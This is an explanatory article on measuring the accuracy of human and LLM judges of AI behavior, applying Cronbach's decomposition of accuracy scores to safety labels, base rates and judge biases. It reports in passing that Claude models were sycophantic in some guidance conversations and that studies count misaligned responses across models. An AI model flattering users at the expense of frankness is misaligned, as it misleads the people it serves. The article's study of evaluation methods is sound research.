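# Decomposing the accuracy of human and model judges of AI behavior

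## What does it mean to judge AI behavior accurately?

A judge of AI behavior is a person or model that labels or scores an AI system's outputs, for example as harmful, correct, or sycophantic (flattering the user at the expense of frankness). Researchers call a judge that is a large language model an LLM judge. Developers collect very large numbers of these labels, and they usually decide whether to trust a judge by checking how often it agrees with reference labels. This measure of accuracy combines several abilities, and a judge can score high on it even if it cannot tell a harmful output from a harmless one.

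### Who judges, and in what form

Human judges range from paid annotators to specialists. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from real work tasks, people in the relevant occupation ranked work without knowing who or what had made it, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. Nobody can label a million conversations at that pace, which is the main reason LLM judges exist. *GDPval* also trained an automated grader to imitate its experts. The grader agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

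LLM judges owe their reputation to figures like these. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early and influential one from Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that strong LLM judges matched human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. AI laboratories now use LLM judges routinely. In its GPT-5 system card, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI reports that language models graded its tests of disallowed content, giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether each output was unsafe.

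Judges can also use formats other than yes or no. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes pointwise scoring, where the judge scores a single response (e.g. from 1 to 10), and pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two responses. Either prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds listwise judging, where the judge considers several responses together.

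The format in which judges score answers affects their results. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges score 15,406 candidate answers under five formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges reused the same few numbers so often that the scale was only as fine as one with 7 to 12 equally used levels. A yes-or-no verdict left several answers tied for best on 77–78% of prompts, so anyone using it to pick the best answer would usually have to choose at random among the tied answers. The comparison formats avoided some of these problems but introduced a bias toward one position in the prompt, and the favored position differed between judges.

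### What the labels decide

A judge's labels are most often used to calculate a rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice of running a model on a set of prompts, having a judge label the responses, and reporting the share that show some behavior. These rates then inform research experiments, capability assessments and release decisions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is an example of the last of these. Before the release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labeled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The same labels indicated a rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, but OpenAI concluded that the model still met its safety bar. It also warned that the labels may lack precision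 for rare behaviors, a serious caveat when all these rates are well under 1%.

Researchers also use labels to rank models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had 15 models from four laboratories respond to 10,000 prompts from a public collection of chats. An OpenAI model then judged whether each response contained anything it considered misaligned, and they ranked the models by their share of "yes" verdicts. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, acknowledge that their judge may have favored OpenAI's other models. The ranking hardly changed when they repeated the exercise with a second judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

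Judges' labels are also used in training, where a wrong label changes the model itself as well as the report about it. Gondara and colleagues studied judges that select which examples a model learns from. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and makes the better-scoring kind more likely, and a grader supplies the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists changes to this grading among the improvements behind that model's better alignment. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes measuring sycophancy in Claude models with an automatic classifier and using the findings to build training data. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when people asked for relationship advice.

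Much depends on these labels, yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most users of LLM judges either treat the verdicts as the truth or address the judges' errors with rules of thumb, such as asking the judge several times and combining the answers.

### Gold labels and base rates

To check a judge, researchers need cases with answers they already accept, called *gold labels*. Collot and colleagues call a collection of prompts, responses and gold labels a golden set. In this field, a judge's accuracy usually means the extent to which its labels match the gold labels.

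The gold labels are usually somebody's opinion as well. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations, includes 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether a response met a medical criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports how well an LLM judge matched those physicians, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance on the "met" and "not met" cases. The LLM judge scored 0.698, while the physicians, each checked against colleagues who had labeled the same item, scored 0.672. The physicians disagreed often enough that no judge could have matched all of them, so the LLM's higher score isn't enough to conclude that it has better medical judgment.

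Accuracy in this sense also differs from consistency. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it consistent but wrong. LLM judges can also be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

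The other quantity that matters before any judging begins is the *base rate*, how often the behavior occurs in the set of cases. It depends on the set as much as on the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 produced harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. On a test set of prompts that OpenAI had picked because they had made earlier models misbehave, the same model did so 21.0% of the time, a rate more than 300 times as high. Base rates also differ between behaviors. In the same ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and broke the self-harm policy in fewer than 4.

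### The four-cell table

Suppose that 1,000 outputs have gold labels and that 50 of them are harmful, a base rate of 5%. A judge answers "harmful" or "safe" to each. Every verdict then falls into one of four cells, depending on what the judge answered and what the gold label is. For one imaginary judge the counts might look like this:

| | Gold label "harmful" (50) | Gold label "safe" (950) |
|---|---|---|
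| Judge answers "harmful" | 40 true positives | 95 false positives |
| Judge answers "safe" | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge labels harmful, here 40/50, or 0.80. *Specificity* is the share of truly safe outputs that it labels safe, here 855/950, or 0.90. Accuracy is the share of all outputs, across both columns, that it labels correctly, here (40 + 855)/1,000, or 89.5%.

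A judge that answers "safe" every time is right about all 950 safe outputs and wrong about all 50 harmful ones, so its accuracy is 95%, its specificity is 1 and its sensitivity is 0. Its accuracy is more than five points higher than that of the judge in the table, even though it finds none of the harmful outputs and the judge in the table finds 40 of them.

Moving the base rate is enough to reverse the order. On a test set like OpenAI's difficult prompts, with 21% of outputs in violation, the always-"safe" judge would be right only 79% of the time, while a judge with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 would be right about 88% of the time. In ordinary traffic, at 63.4 violations per 100,000, the always-"safe" judge would climb to 99.94% and the other would sit at 90%. Neither judge has changed between the two settings. (This assumes that the second judge's sensitivity and specificity carry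 over from easy cases to hard ones, which in practice they may not.)

The difficulty is much older than AI. In 1884 Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of experimental tornado forecasts, an episode Murphy recounts in *The Finley affair* (1996). Because tornadoes are rare, correct forecasts of no tornado far outnumber the other three combinations of forecast and outcome, as shown in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from Australian weather researchers at CAWCR.

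The counterpart of the always-"safe" judge is one that calls every answer "correct". As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes, such a judge gives the model under test a score of 100%, whatever the model's true accuracy. Real judges are seldom so extreme, but they do favor one label over another. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) had language models label individual sentences as harmful or not. The models caught most of the harmful sentences, often more than 85–95%. But they also labeled 60–70% of all sentences harmful when the true share was between 10% and 40%, and often fewer than 30% of the sentences they flagged were harmful.

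The judge in the table has a milder form of the same problem. It finds most of the harmful outputs, but only 40 of the 135 outputs it flags are harmful, so anyone who treated all its verdicts as correct would report a harm rate of 13.5% instead of 5%.

A real choice between judges tends to involve a trade between missed violations and false alarms, unlike the comparison with a judge that reads nothing. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 labeled cases, 83 of which were safety violations. One judge found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms; the other found 47 and raised 69. The second judge is more accurate, at 0.90 to the first's 0.85. The better choice depends on what the labels are for, and a team trying to catch violations might well prefer the first judge, which missed 20, to the second, which missed 36.

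### What a judge may know

A judge can know three things: how common a behavior is overall, how common it is in a given kind of case, and whether a particular case shows it. Anthropic's sycophancy figures, quoted by Willison (2026), illustrate the difference between the first two. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

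A judge could memorize these numbers and never read Claude's replies. If it knew only the overall rate, its best policy for yes-or-no verdicts would be to answer "not sycophantic" every time, and it would agree with the classifier on 91% of conversations. If it also knew the rates by topic, it could flag every conversation about spirituality or relationships. Because sycophancy is more common in those topics, it would flag a larger share of the sycophantic conversations than of the others, and its sensitivity and specificity together would look better than guessing. But it would give the same label to two conversations about spirituality even if Claude flattered the user in one and pushed back in the other.

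Telling those two conversations apart takes *discrimination*, the ability to separate cases that show a behavior from cases that do not. Knowing what is typical is also useful. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways after release by having it answer real past conversations and counting the failures. Their baseline assumed that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. The method came closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but on average, by the scoring rule they had registered in advance, it did no better. It helped mainly in the categories where the rate had shifted by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer in 8 of those 11.

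Rates by topic are useful too. Anthropic directed its training work at relationship guidance because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations. To make that decision, it needed to know how sycophancy was spread across topics, but it didn't need a correct verdict on any single conversation.

Knowing what is typical is not enough for other uses. A filter that blocks harmful replies has to judge each reply correctly, and a grader choosing between two answers to the same question gets no help from knowing how answers to such questions usually turn out. For these uses, the source of a judge's accuracy matters a great deal, but it can't be determined from the overall accuracy score. In the 1950s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach studied the same problem in people judging other people and split the accuracy score into four components. Statisticians have since devised metrics that discount agreement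 due to chance. For the people and models that now judge AI outputs, the question is how much of their agreement with the gold labels comes from knowing what is typical and how much comes from telling one case from another.

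## What did Cronbach find inside an accuracy score?

In the early 1950s, many psychologists measured empathy with a questionnaire. Two people described themselves on a personality inventory, and then one of them, the judge, filled it in again with the answers he thought the other had given. The closer his predictions were to the other person's real answers, the more "empathy", "social sensitivity" or "diagnostic competence" the researchers credited him with. *Errors and Mistakes* (Funder, 1987) traces this research back to the 1930s, when Vernon asked people to predict how they, their friends and strangers would do on tests of intelligence and personality.

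The scores were hard to interpret, and several researchers found that a judge's score was barely consistent between occasions. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954) explained why, almost entirely with algebra. Cronbach wrote the report for a US Navy research project and published it as a journal article the following year.

In one of Cronbach's examples, a researcher named Dymond had reported that people who judge others accurately are also easy for others to judge. Cronbach offered an explanation based on how people use rating scales, which doesn't depend on openness or social skill. People differ in which part of a scale they use, whatever the question. Answers in the usual part are easy to predict because most judges put their predictions there too. Cronbach wrote that this would happen even if the judge had never met the person.

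### Splitting the error

Suppose a judge predicts how N people, whom psychologists call *targets*, will answer k questions. Target o's real answer to question i is xₒᵢ, and the judge's prediction of it is yₒᵢ. A bar marks an average, so x̄ₒ is target o's average answer over all the questions, x̄ᵢ is the average answer to question i over all the targets, and x̄ is the average of all the answers. ȳₒ, ȳᵢ and ȳ are the same averages of the judge's predictions.

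Cronbach squared each error, added up the squares for each target, and averaged over targets:

D² = (1/N) Σₒ Σᵢ (yₒᵢ − xₒᵢ)²

A low D² therefore means the judge is accurate. With yes-or-no questions, a prediction can only be off by 0 or 1, so squaring makes no difference and D² is the average number of wrong predictions per target.

Every real answer is the sum of four pieces. It starts from the overall average, x̄. To this we add the amount by which the target tends to answer above or below average (x̄ₒ − x̄) and the amount by which the question tends to draw high or low answers (x̄ᵢ − x̄). The remainder, x′ₒᵢ = xₒᵢ − x̄ₒ − x̄ᵢ + x̄, is whatever is peculiar to this target on this question. The predictions split in the same way, with y′ₒᵢ as the remainder, so the error on any one answer is

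yₒᵢ − xₒᵢ = (ȳ − x̄) + [(ȳₒ − ȳ) − (x̄ₒ − x̄)] + [(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)] + (y′ₒᵢ − x′ₒᵢ)

Squaring a sum usually leaves cross-products of one piece with another. Here they cancel when we add over all targets and questions, because every piece after ȳ − x̄ is a deviation from an average and such deviations add up to zero. D² is then simply the sum of four squared terms:

| Component | Its contribution to D² | What the judge got wrong |
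|---|---|---|
| Elevation | k(ȳ − x̄)² | The general level of the answers |
| Differential elevation | (k/N) Σₒ [(ȳₒ − ȳ) − (x̄ₒ − x̄)]² | Which targets score higher overall |
| Stereotype accuracy | Σᵢ [(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)]² | Which questions draw higher answers |
| Differential accuracy | (1/N) Σₒ Σᵢ (y′ₒᵢ − x′ₒᵢ)² | Which target stands out on which question |

The names can mislead, because all four terms measure error, so a judge with good stereotype accuracy has a small stereotype accuracy term. Kenny (2021) explains the terms more plainly for the case where a high score on every trait is good. Elevation is then about whether the judge is too positive or too negative in general, and differential elevation is about whether the judge knows which targets are good and which are bad. Stereotype accuracy concerns how people in general vary from trait to trait. Differential accuracy concerns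 how the targets differ from one another on particular traits.

An invented example shows how much a single total can hide. Four people rate themselves from 1 to 10 on how sociable and how tidy they are, and two judges predict their answers.

| Target | Sociable: real answer | Judge A | Judge B | Tidy: real answer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
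| Ben | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cal | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Dee | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Both judges miss every answer by one point, so D² is 2 for each of them, and they would also tie on any other measure based on the size of the errors. But Judge A makes the same prediction for everybody. It happens to be the right average for each question, so the elevation and stereotype accuracy terms are both zero. Half of A's error is differential elevation, because A misses that Ann rates herself higher than Ben on both questions. The other half is differential accuracy, because Cal and Dee have the same average, 5, and A misses that Cal is the sociable, untidy one. Judge B gets all of these differences right but is one point too high every time, so all of B's error is elevation.

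Cronbach complained that researchers interpreted totals like these psychologically without knowing which component was responsible. Chowdhry and Newcomb, for instance, asked members of groups to estimate what percentage of their group would agree with various attitude statements, and found that leaders estimated more accurately than other members. Because the score mixed elevation with stereotype accuracy, the leaders may have understood their groups better, or they may only have used the right part of the percentage scale more often.

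Judges can also learn a scale's typical values from very little information. Cronbach cites an experiment in which Lorge and Diamond had judges estimate what proportion of people would pass each item on an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated 0.73 with the real proportions and the worst judges' 0.56. After Lorge and Diamond told the judges how difficult a few of the items were, the worst judges' correlation rose to 0.73, while the best judges' rose only to 0.77.

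### Spread and correlation

Apart from elevation, each component splits once more. Take differential elevation. It compares two lists of numbers, the judge's predicted deviations for the targets and the targets' real deviations, and both lists average zero. Let s be the standard deviation of the judge's list, t the standard deviation of the real one, and r the correlation between them. The average squared difference between the two lists is

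s² + t² − 2rst

The first two terms come from squaring each list. The last comes from multiplying the two lists together, since the average product of two lists that both average zero is r × s × t, by the definition of a correlation. Multiplying the expression by k gives the differential elevation term. The same expression gives stereotype accuracy when the standard deviations and the correlation are taken over questions instead of targets. The differential accuracy term is the sum of one such expression for each question, taken over targets.

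Cronbach therefore counted seven aspects of a judge's performance: elevation, plus a spread and a correlation for each of the other three components. The spread s measures how much the judge thinks people (or questions) differ, which is a habit the judge can have without any contact with the targets. The correlation r measures how well the judge places people (or questions) relative to one another. D² does not show whether a judge is good at one and bad at the other.

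Cronbach recommended that researchers studying empathy in the ordinary sense use the correlations for differential elevation and differential accuracy, because only these measure sensitivity to differences between individuals. He also told them to remove the stereotype components from their measures. But he still thought those components mattered for training. A judge's picture of the typical person affects every judgment, and Cronbach thought correcting errors in that picture might be the most effective way to train leaders, teachers and clinicians. Elevation interested him least, since it may reflect little more than how a judge interprets the words on the scale.

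### How much should a judge differentiate?

With r and t fixed, we can ask which s makes the error smallest. The derivative of s² + t² − 2rst with respect to s is 2s − 2rt, and it equals zero when

s = rt

The best spread for a judge's predictions is the true spread multiplied by the correlation between the predictions and the truth. Predictions should vary as much as the truth only if the judge has perfect insight. They should vary less as insight decreases, and a judge with no insight should predict the same thing for everybody.

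Cronbach considered a judge whose correlation with the truth is 0.40, which would be respectable for most judgments of personality. Suppose this judge knows how much people really differ and spreads the predictions just as widely, so that s = t. The error is then t² + t² − 0.8t², or 1.20 times the true variance t². A judge who knows nothing about individuals and gives everyone the average has s = 0 and an error of t². So the first judge scores worse despite having some insight into individuals. If the first judge had shrunk the spread to 0.40t, the error would have been 0.16t² + t² − 0.32t², or 0.84 times the true variance.

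The same sums for other correlations show how much insight a judge needs before full differentiation pays:

| Correlation with the truth | Error at full spread (s = t) | Error with no differentiation (s = 0) | Error at the best spread (s = rt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

All errors are expressed as multiples of the true variance. A judge whose ratings vary as much as the true scores needs a correlation above 0.50 just to have a smaller error than someone who rates every individual at the true average.

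Cronbach's own example was a teacher guessing the IQs of a class. Unless the teacher is a perfect judge, the guesses should vary less than the IQs, which have a standard deviation of about 16. A teacher who knew that figure might try to match it. If the guesses had a correlation of 0.40 with the IQs, matching it would give a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 17.5 points. Guessing the class average for every child would reduce the error to 16, and guesses with the same correlation but a standard deviation of 6.4 would reduce it to about 14.7.

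Cronbach concluded from this that teachers should treat pupils differently only where they can judge the differences well, although teachers were then trained to fit their methods to each pupil. A teacher can judge past achievement in arithmetic fairly well, so giving pupils different work may help them. Creative potential in art is much harder to judge, and there Cronbach thought it would be "a great mistake" to treat pupils differently. His evidence that people do make this kind of mistake came from Gage, who had found that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the stranger.

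Cronbach derived this result for squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. He expected something similar for other measures but could not derive it. The result also doesn't apply to ranking. If a judge doubles or halves all the predicted differences, r and the order of the targets stay the same. Exaggeration therefore does no harm when a teacher only has to choose the five strongest pupils, but it does when someone uses the predictions as numbers.

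### Eight interviewers at Cornell

Cronbach tried his method on data that Bronfenbrenner and Dempsey had collected at Cornell University. Eight applicants for interviewer jobs had interviewed one another in pairs. After each interview, both people answered questions about how it had gone, such as how much at ease they had felt, and predicted their partner's answers. Cronbach used eight of the nineteen questions, each with a four-point scale.

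He also took two shortcuts. He treated the average of each person's answers over all seven interviews as their true answer, and he counted everyone's description of themselves as a perfect prediction, which gave him a table of eight judges by eight targets. He warned that with so few people, the numbers could illustrate the method but could not support general conclusions.

The judges were far better at predicting which questions would draw higher answers than at telling people apart. Their correlations with the truth averaged a little over 0.7 for questions, but were mostly positive and low for people. Judge 8's correlation for questions, the stereotype correlation, was 0.92, but this judge exaggerated the differences between questions. The average answers to the eight questions had a standard deviation of 0.44, while judge 8's predictions had one of 0.76. With these figures, the formula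 gives an average squared error of about 0.16 per question. Predicting the same average for every question would have given an error of 0.19, which is only slightly worse. Judge 8 could have reduced the error to 0.03 just by predicting smaller differences.

Cronbach's most instructive result was about differential accuracy. He measured how consistent each judge's score was from one question to the next, using his coefficient alpha, which approaches 1 when scores on different questions rise and fall together. For differential accuracy, alpha was 0.73. Some judges were consistently good and others consistently bad, as we would expect if the score measured a real ability to read people.

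He then calculated alpha separately for the two components, and got 0.79 for the judges' spreads and 0.18 for their correlations with the truth. The judges were consistent in how different they assumed people to be, but a judge who was good at telling people apart on one question was hardly more likely than anyone else to be good at it on the next. Since nearly all the judges had low correlations, assuming large differences consistently hurt their scores, and those who assumed small differences looked like better judges.

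Eight people are very few, but other researchers' findings pointed in the same direction. Stone and Leavitt found that judges' accuracy had little consistency across different children, but a median consistency of 0.63 between two halves of a test about the *same* child. They traced this to judges who had a settled favorable view of a child or who habitually assumed that people are alike. A few years later, Crow and Hammond found that judges' rating habits carried over from one situation to another. Borman (1979) reports in *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness* that when Crow and Hammond removed those habits, the reliability of differential accuracy fell to almost nothing.

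Cronbach also noticed in the Cornell data that judges have views about which traits go together, and that these views can be wrong. Judge 3, one of the poorer predictors, expected the people who expressed their feelings most openly to be the least at ease, but in the real answers openness and ease went together. Cronbach called such a set of expectations the judge's "implicit theory of personality" and suspected that judges were mostly unaware of their own. A familiar case is *halo*, where a judge's general impression of someone affects the scores the judge gives them on separate traits.

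Expectations like these can make a judge look skilled with some targets and unskilled with others. In a study by Crow that Cronbach describes, judges predicted two results for each of ten patients on a vocabulary test: the first word the patient would miss and the highest level the patient would reach. Across patients, the judges tended to assume that the two results would agree. With five of the patients, judges who were accurate about one result were significantly more likely to be accurate about the other, and with two patients they were significantly less likely. The difference depended almost entirely on whether the patient's two results did agree.

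### Later ways of dividing accuracy

Cronbach's split analyzes one judge at a time, across many targets and traits. Kenny's *social relations model* analyzes one trait at a time, across many judges and targets, usually in a group whose members all rate one another. If Kim rates Khloé's friendliness, Kenny treats the rating as the group average plus three effects: how Kim sees people in general, how people in general see Khloé, and the remainder, which is Kim's unique impression of Khloé. Cronbach's first question was who is a good judge, whereas Kenny's model is better suited to studying how accurate people are on the whole and what they are accurate about.

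Researchers can match each of these effects against the targets' behavior. *Generalized accuracy* is the correlation between how others see a person on average and how that person generally behaves. *Dyadic accuracy* is about whether Kim's unique impression of Khloé matches the way Khloé behaves with Kim in particular. *Perceiver accuracy* is about whether people who see others as friendly really do meet with more friendliness. (There is also an elevation accuracy, much like Cronbach's, but researchers can only measure it if the ratings and the behavior are on the same scale, which is rare.)

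Kenny lists three studies that used observed behavior as the truth. Levesque and Kenny found a generalized accuracy of 0.56 for strangers' ratings of extraversion. Among fraternity members playing a competitive game, generalized accuracy was 0.43 for competitiveness and 0.63 for extraversion. For ten-year-old boys' ratings of one another's aggressiveness, it was 0.56. None of the studies found dyadic or perceiver accuracy. Groups were fairly good at picking out who was extraverted or aggressive, but there was no sign that individuals knew anything special about how a person would behave toward them. Kenny says he and his colleagues were surprised to find no dyadic accuracy, and he points to indirect evidence elsewhere that it exists.

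The group's average impression is also more accurate than any one member's. Kenny estimates that a single judge's ratings correlate about 0.32 with the truth, which he translates into being right about 66% of the time where guessing would be right 50% of the time. By Cronbach's formula, if such a judge predicted differences as large as the real ones, the error would be 1.36 times the true variance. The judge would make a smaller error by rating everyone as average.

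Judd and Park (1993), in *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes*, extended the approach to beliefs about social groups, where the target is a whole category of people. Jeremy Biesanz's *social accuracy model* combines elements of Cronbach's and Kenny's decompositions, and current research usually uses its terms. *Normative accuracy* is how closely a judge's impression of a target matches the average person's trait profile. *Distinctive accuracy* is how closely the impression matches the ways the target differs from that profile.

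Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, show how the model works in practice. They brought 547 students together in small groups, had them talk in pairs for two or three minutes, and then had them rate each other on 24 traits. Leaving out pairs who already knew each other, this gave 2,851 pairs of judge and target. They then fitted an equation of this form to the ratings:

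rating = b₀ + b₁ × (average person's score on the trait) + b₂ × (target's departure from that average) + error

The slope b₁ is normative accuracy and b₂ is distinctive accuracy. They correspond to Cronbach's stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy, but only roughly, because b₂ also reflects whether a target scores high or low across all the traits, which Cronbach would have put under differential elevation. Because both are slopes, they depend on the spread of the judge's ratings as well as on the correlation. A judge who exaggerates every difference between targets gets a larger b₂ than one who ranks them equally well but rates them more cautiously.

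Tissera and colleagues note that people generally show less distinctive accuracy than normative accuracy. Judges can achieve much of their normative accuracy just by knowing that most people are, for example, more outgoing than careless. A judge who thinks well of everybody will match the average profile without even knowing what is typical, because people tend to describe themselves in flattering terms, which makes the average profile flattering too. To separate this effect from knowledge of what is typical, Tissera and colleagues had 30 other students rate how socially desirable each trait was, and added those ratings to the equation.

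Normative and distinctive accuracy may even trade off against each other. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* describes an experiment based on a prediction from another of Kenny's models. According to that prediction, people who try hard to be accurate should notice more of what is unique to a target, and their impressions should resemble the average person less. If so, effort raises distinctive accuracy but lowers normative accuracy, and a total score could stay the same or fall.

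Researchers have used the same tools to revisit whether some people are better judges than others, after earlier research suggested that the differences were minimal. Rogers and Biesanz's *Reassessing the good judge of personality* (2019) found in four large samples that good judges did form more accurate impressions, but that the advantage showed when the target was easy to read. This fits with Cronbach's difficulty in finding stable differences, since a judge can't use cues that a target doesn't give. Good judges may therefore not stand out in a test made up of hard-to-read targets.

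### Ratings of performance at work

Outside the study of personality, industrial psychologists took Cronbach's advice most seriously, because employers use supervisors' ratings to decide on promotions and pay, and because a "true" score is easier to find for a piece of work than for a trait like dominance.

Borman's study is a good example of their method. He began with profiles of how well 16 imaginary employees should perform, half of them managers dealing with a difficult subordinate and half recruiters interviewing a candidate. He had scripts written to match the profiles, and actors performed them on videotape. Fourteen experts studied the scripts, watched the tapes and rated each performance on six or seven aspects of the job. Their average ratings agreed closely with the original profiles (the median correlation was 0.91), so he used these averages as the true scores. Then 146 students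 watched the tapes and rated the performances.

Borman scored the students on differential accuracy only. He argued that it is the only appropriate index in most situations, because we usually want to know whether a rater can rank people correctly on some quality. He defined it more loosely than Cronbach did, as the correlation, across the people rated, between the ratings on a given quality and the true scores on it. This removes the rater's elevation and spread but leaves in any general impression of who is good and who is bad, which Cronbach would have counted separately. A student who judged each manager well overall but couldn't judge particular skills could still score well. The students' personalities, abilities and backgrounds, which Borman had measured with a long battery of tests, accounted for 17% of the differences in their accuracy scores.

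*Relationship between observational accuracy and accuracy in evaluating performance*, a smaller experiment from 1982, measured all four components. In it, 44 undergraduates watched videotapes of four graduate students lecturing, then rated how often the lecturers did certain things and how well they taught. Students who were accurate on one component, such as elevation or differential accuracy, when rating behavior tended to be accurate on the same component when rating quality. But the components were independent of one another. According to Borman, Cline had reached much the same conclusion in 1964. There seems to be no general ability to rate people accurately, so someone who knows which lecturer is best overall may not know what each lecturer is best at.

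### Must researchers measure the components?

Cronbach wanted researchers to measure accuracy better, but most of them stopped measuring it for a long time. Funder describes "an abrupt and nearly complete halt" after the 1955 article, whose mathematics struck many psychologists as difficult and unanswerable. They turned to laboratory experiments on how people form judgments, which did not address what the person being judged was really like. By the 1980s the field had produced many studies of human error, most of which measured how far people departed from a rule of logic or statistics on an artificial task. Funder thought these studies were a poor substitute for research on accuracy, because a habit that produces errors in the laboratory may serve people well in ordinary life. He argued that researchers can find out whether people judge one another accurately only by comparing people's judgments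 of real people with outside evidence, such as how the people being judged later behave.

Kenny gives much the same history, and says that Cronbach's critique "killed accuracy research for a generation". He and Funder also agree that it need not have done so. Funder thinks Cronbach's main demand was that researchers separate a judge's habits in using the scale from the part of a judgment that is about the target, which Funder considers neither impossible nor especially hard. Kenny allows that accuracy may have been too complicated to measure in 1955 but says that it no longer is. He thinks the lasting point of the critique is that accuracy has several components, and that judgments have to be compared with the truth on each of them.

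The social psychologist Lee Jussim argues that researchers don't have to break accuracy into components to establish that a judgment is accurate, though he grants that components help explain why it is. In the book chapter *Accuracy*, he gives the example of his own correct prediction that the baseball player Mike Piazza would hit a home run with the bases loaded. He might have made it because he thinks well of all players, because he expects home runs from every batter, because he rates Piazza highly, or because he saw something particular in that situation. Only the last reason would show much skill at prediction, but the prediction was right whatever the reason. Jussim also points to several productive lines of research that never mention components, including Funder's.

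The lack of an agreed set of components also supports Jussim's position. Cronbach, Kenny, and Judd and Park each divide accuracy differently, and the algebra doesn't show that any one division is correct. Even which components count as accuracy depends partly on the purpose. Kenny says most analysts regard differential elevation and differential accuracy as real accuracy, and elevation and stereotype accuracy as artifacts, but he adds that the last two are meaningful in some situations. For example, someone planning how many beds a hospital needs would care mostly about those two.

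Jussim also claims that a simple correlation between judgments and truth removes many of the artifacts Cronbach identified, but this holds only for some correlations. Kenny distinguishes correlations taken across targets on one trait from those taken across traits for one target. In the invented example above, Judge A's predictions never vary from one target to another, so A gets no credit if we correlate them with the real answers one question at a time. Pooling all eight answers into one correlation removes elevation but keeps the stereotype, so A scores 0.71 purely for knowing that people rate themselves as more sociable than tidy.

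Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. A's predictions were exactly as good as B's for these four targets, but they may not be for another group. Suppose both judges move on to a group whose members differ from one another in the same ways, but who average 4 for sociable and 6 for tidy, where the first group averaged 6 for sociable and 4 for tidy. If B still sees the differences between people and still predicts a point too high, B's total squared error over the eight answers stays at 8. If A still predicts 6 for sociable and 4 for tidy, A's total rises from 8 to 40.

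## How does the decomposition apply to scores of AI outputs?

Cronbach's algebra can be applied to AI outputs as well as people. It needs a table of a judge's scores and a second table of the same shape that researchers accept as correct. With AI, outputs replace the people judged, rubric criteria replace the questionnaire items, and gold scores replace people's descriptions of themselves. Industrial psychologists had already replaced the questionnaire with ratings of work. In *The Effect of Multi-Rater Consensus on Performance Rating Accuracy*, Picardi had 96 people watch a video of teams solving a problem and rate them on communication, collaboration and decision making, then calculated all four of Cronbach's components.

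No published study appears to calculate all four components for LLM judges. Researchers have published figures that correspond to single components, but they generally don't connect them to Cronbach's work, so matching the figures to his components is an interpretation.

### What each component means for AI outputs

Elevation is the gap between the judge's average score and the average gold score. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small LLM judges with human raters. On average, Llama-3-8B scored the outputs 23.04 points higher than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B 9.54 points higher. Llama's typical error, ignoring its direction, was 27.71 points, so most of that error was probably leniency.

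Differential elevation concerns which outputs score higher overall, or which models do if models are the targets. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and an LLM judge scored work that participants had produced with GPT and Claude models. The people gave the GPT work an average of 3.52 and the Claude work 3.40, while the judge gave them 3.85 and 3.56. The judge also scored the GPT work higher, but by 0.29 instead of 0.12, and its scores were about 0.25 too high on average, which is an error in elevation. If the two families count equally, elevation contributes 0.060 to the squared error in these averages and the exaggerated difference only 0.007.

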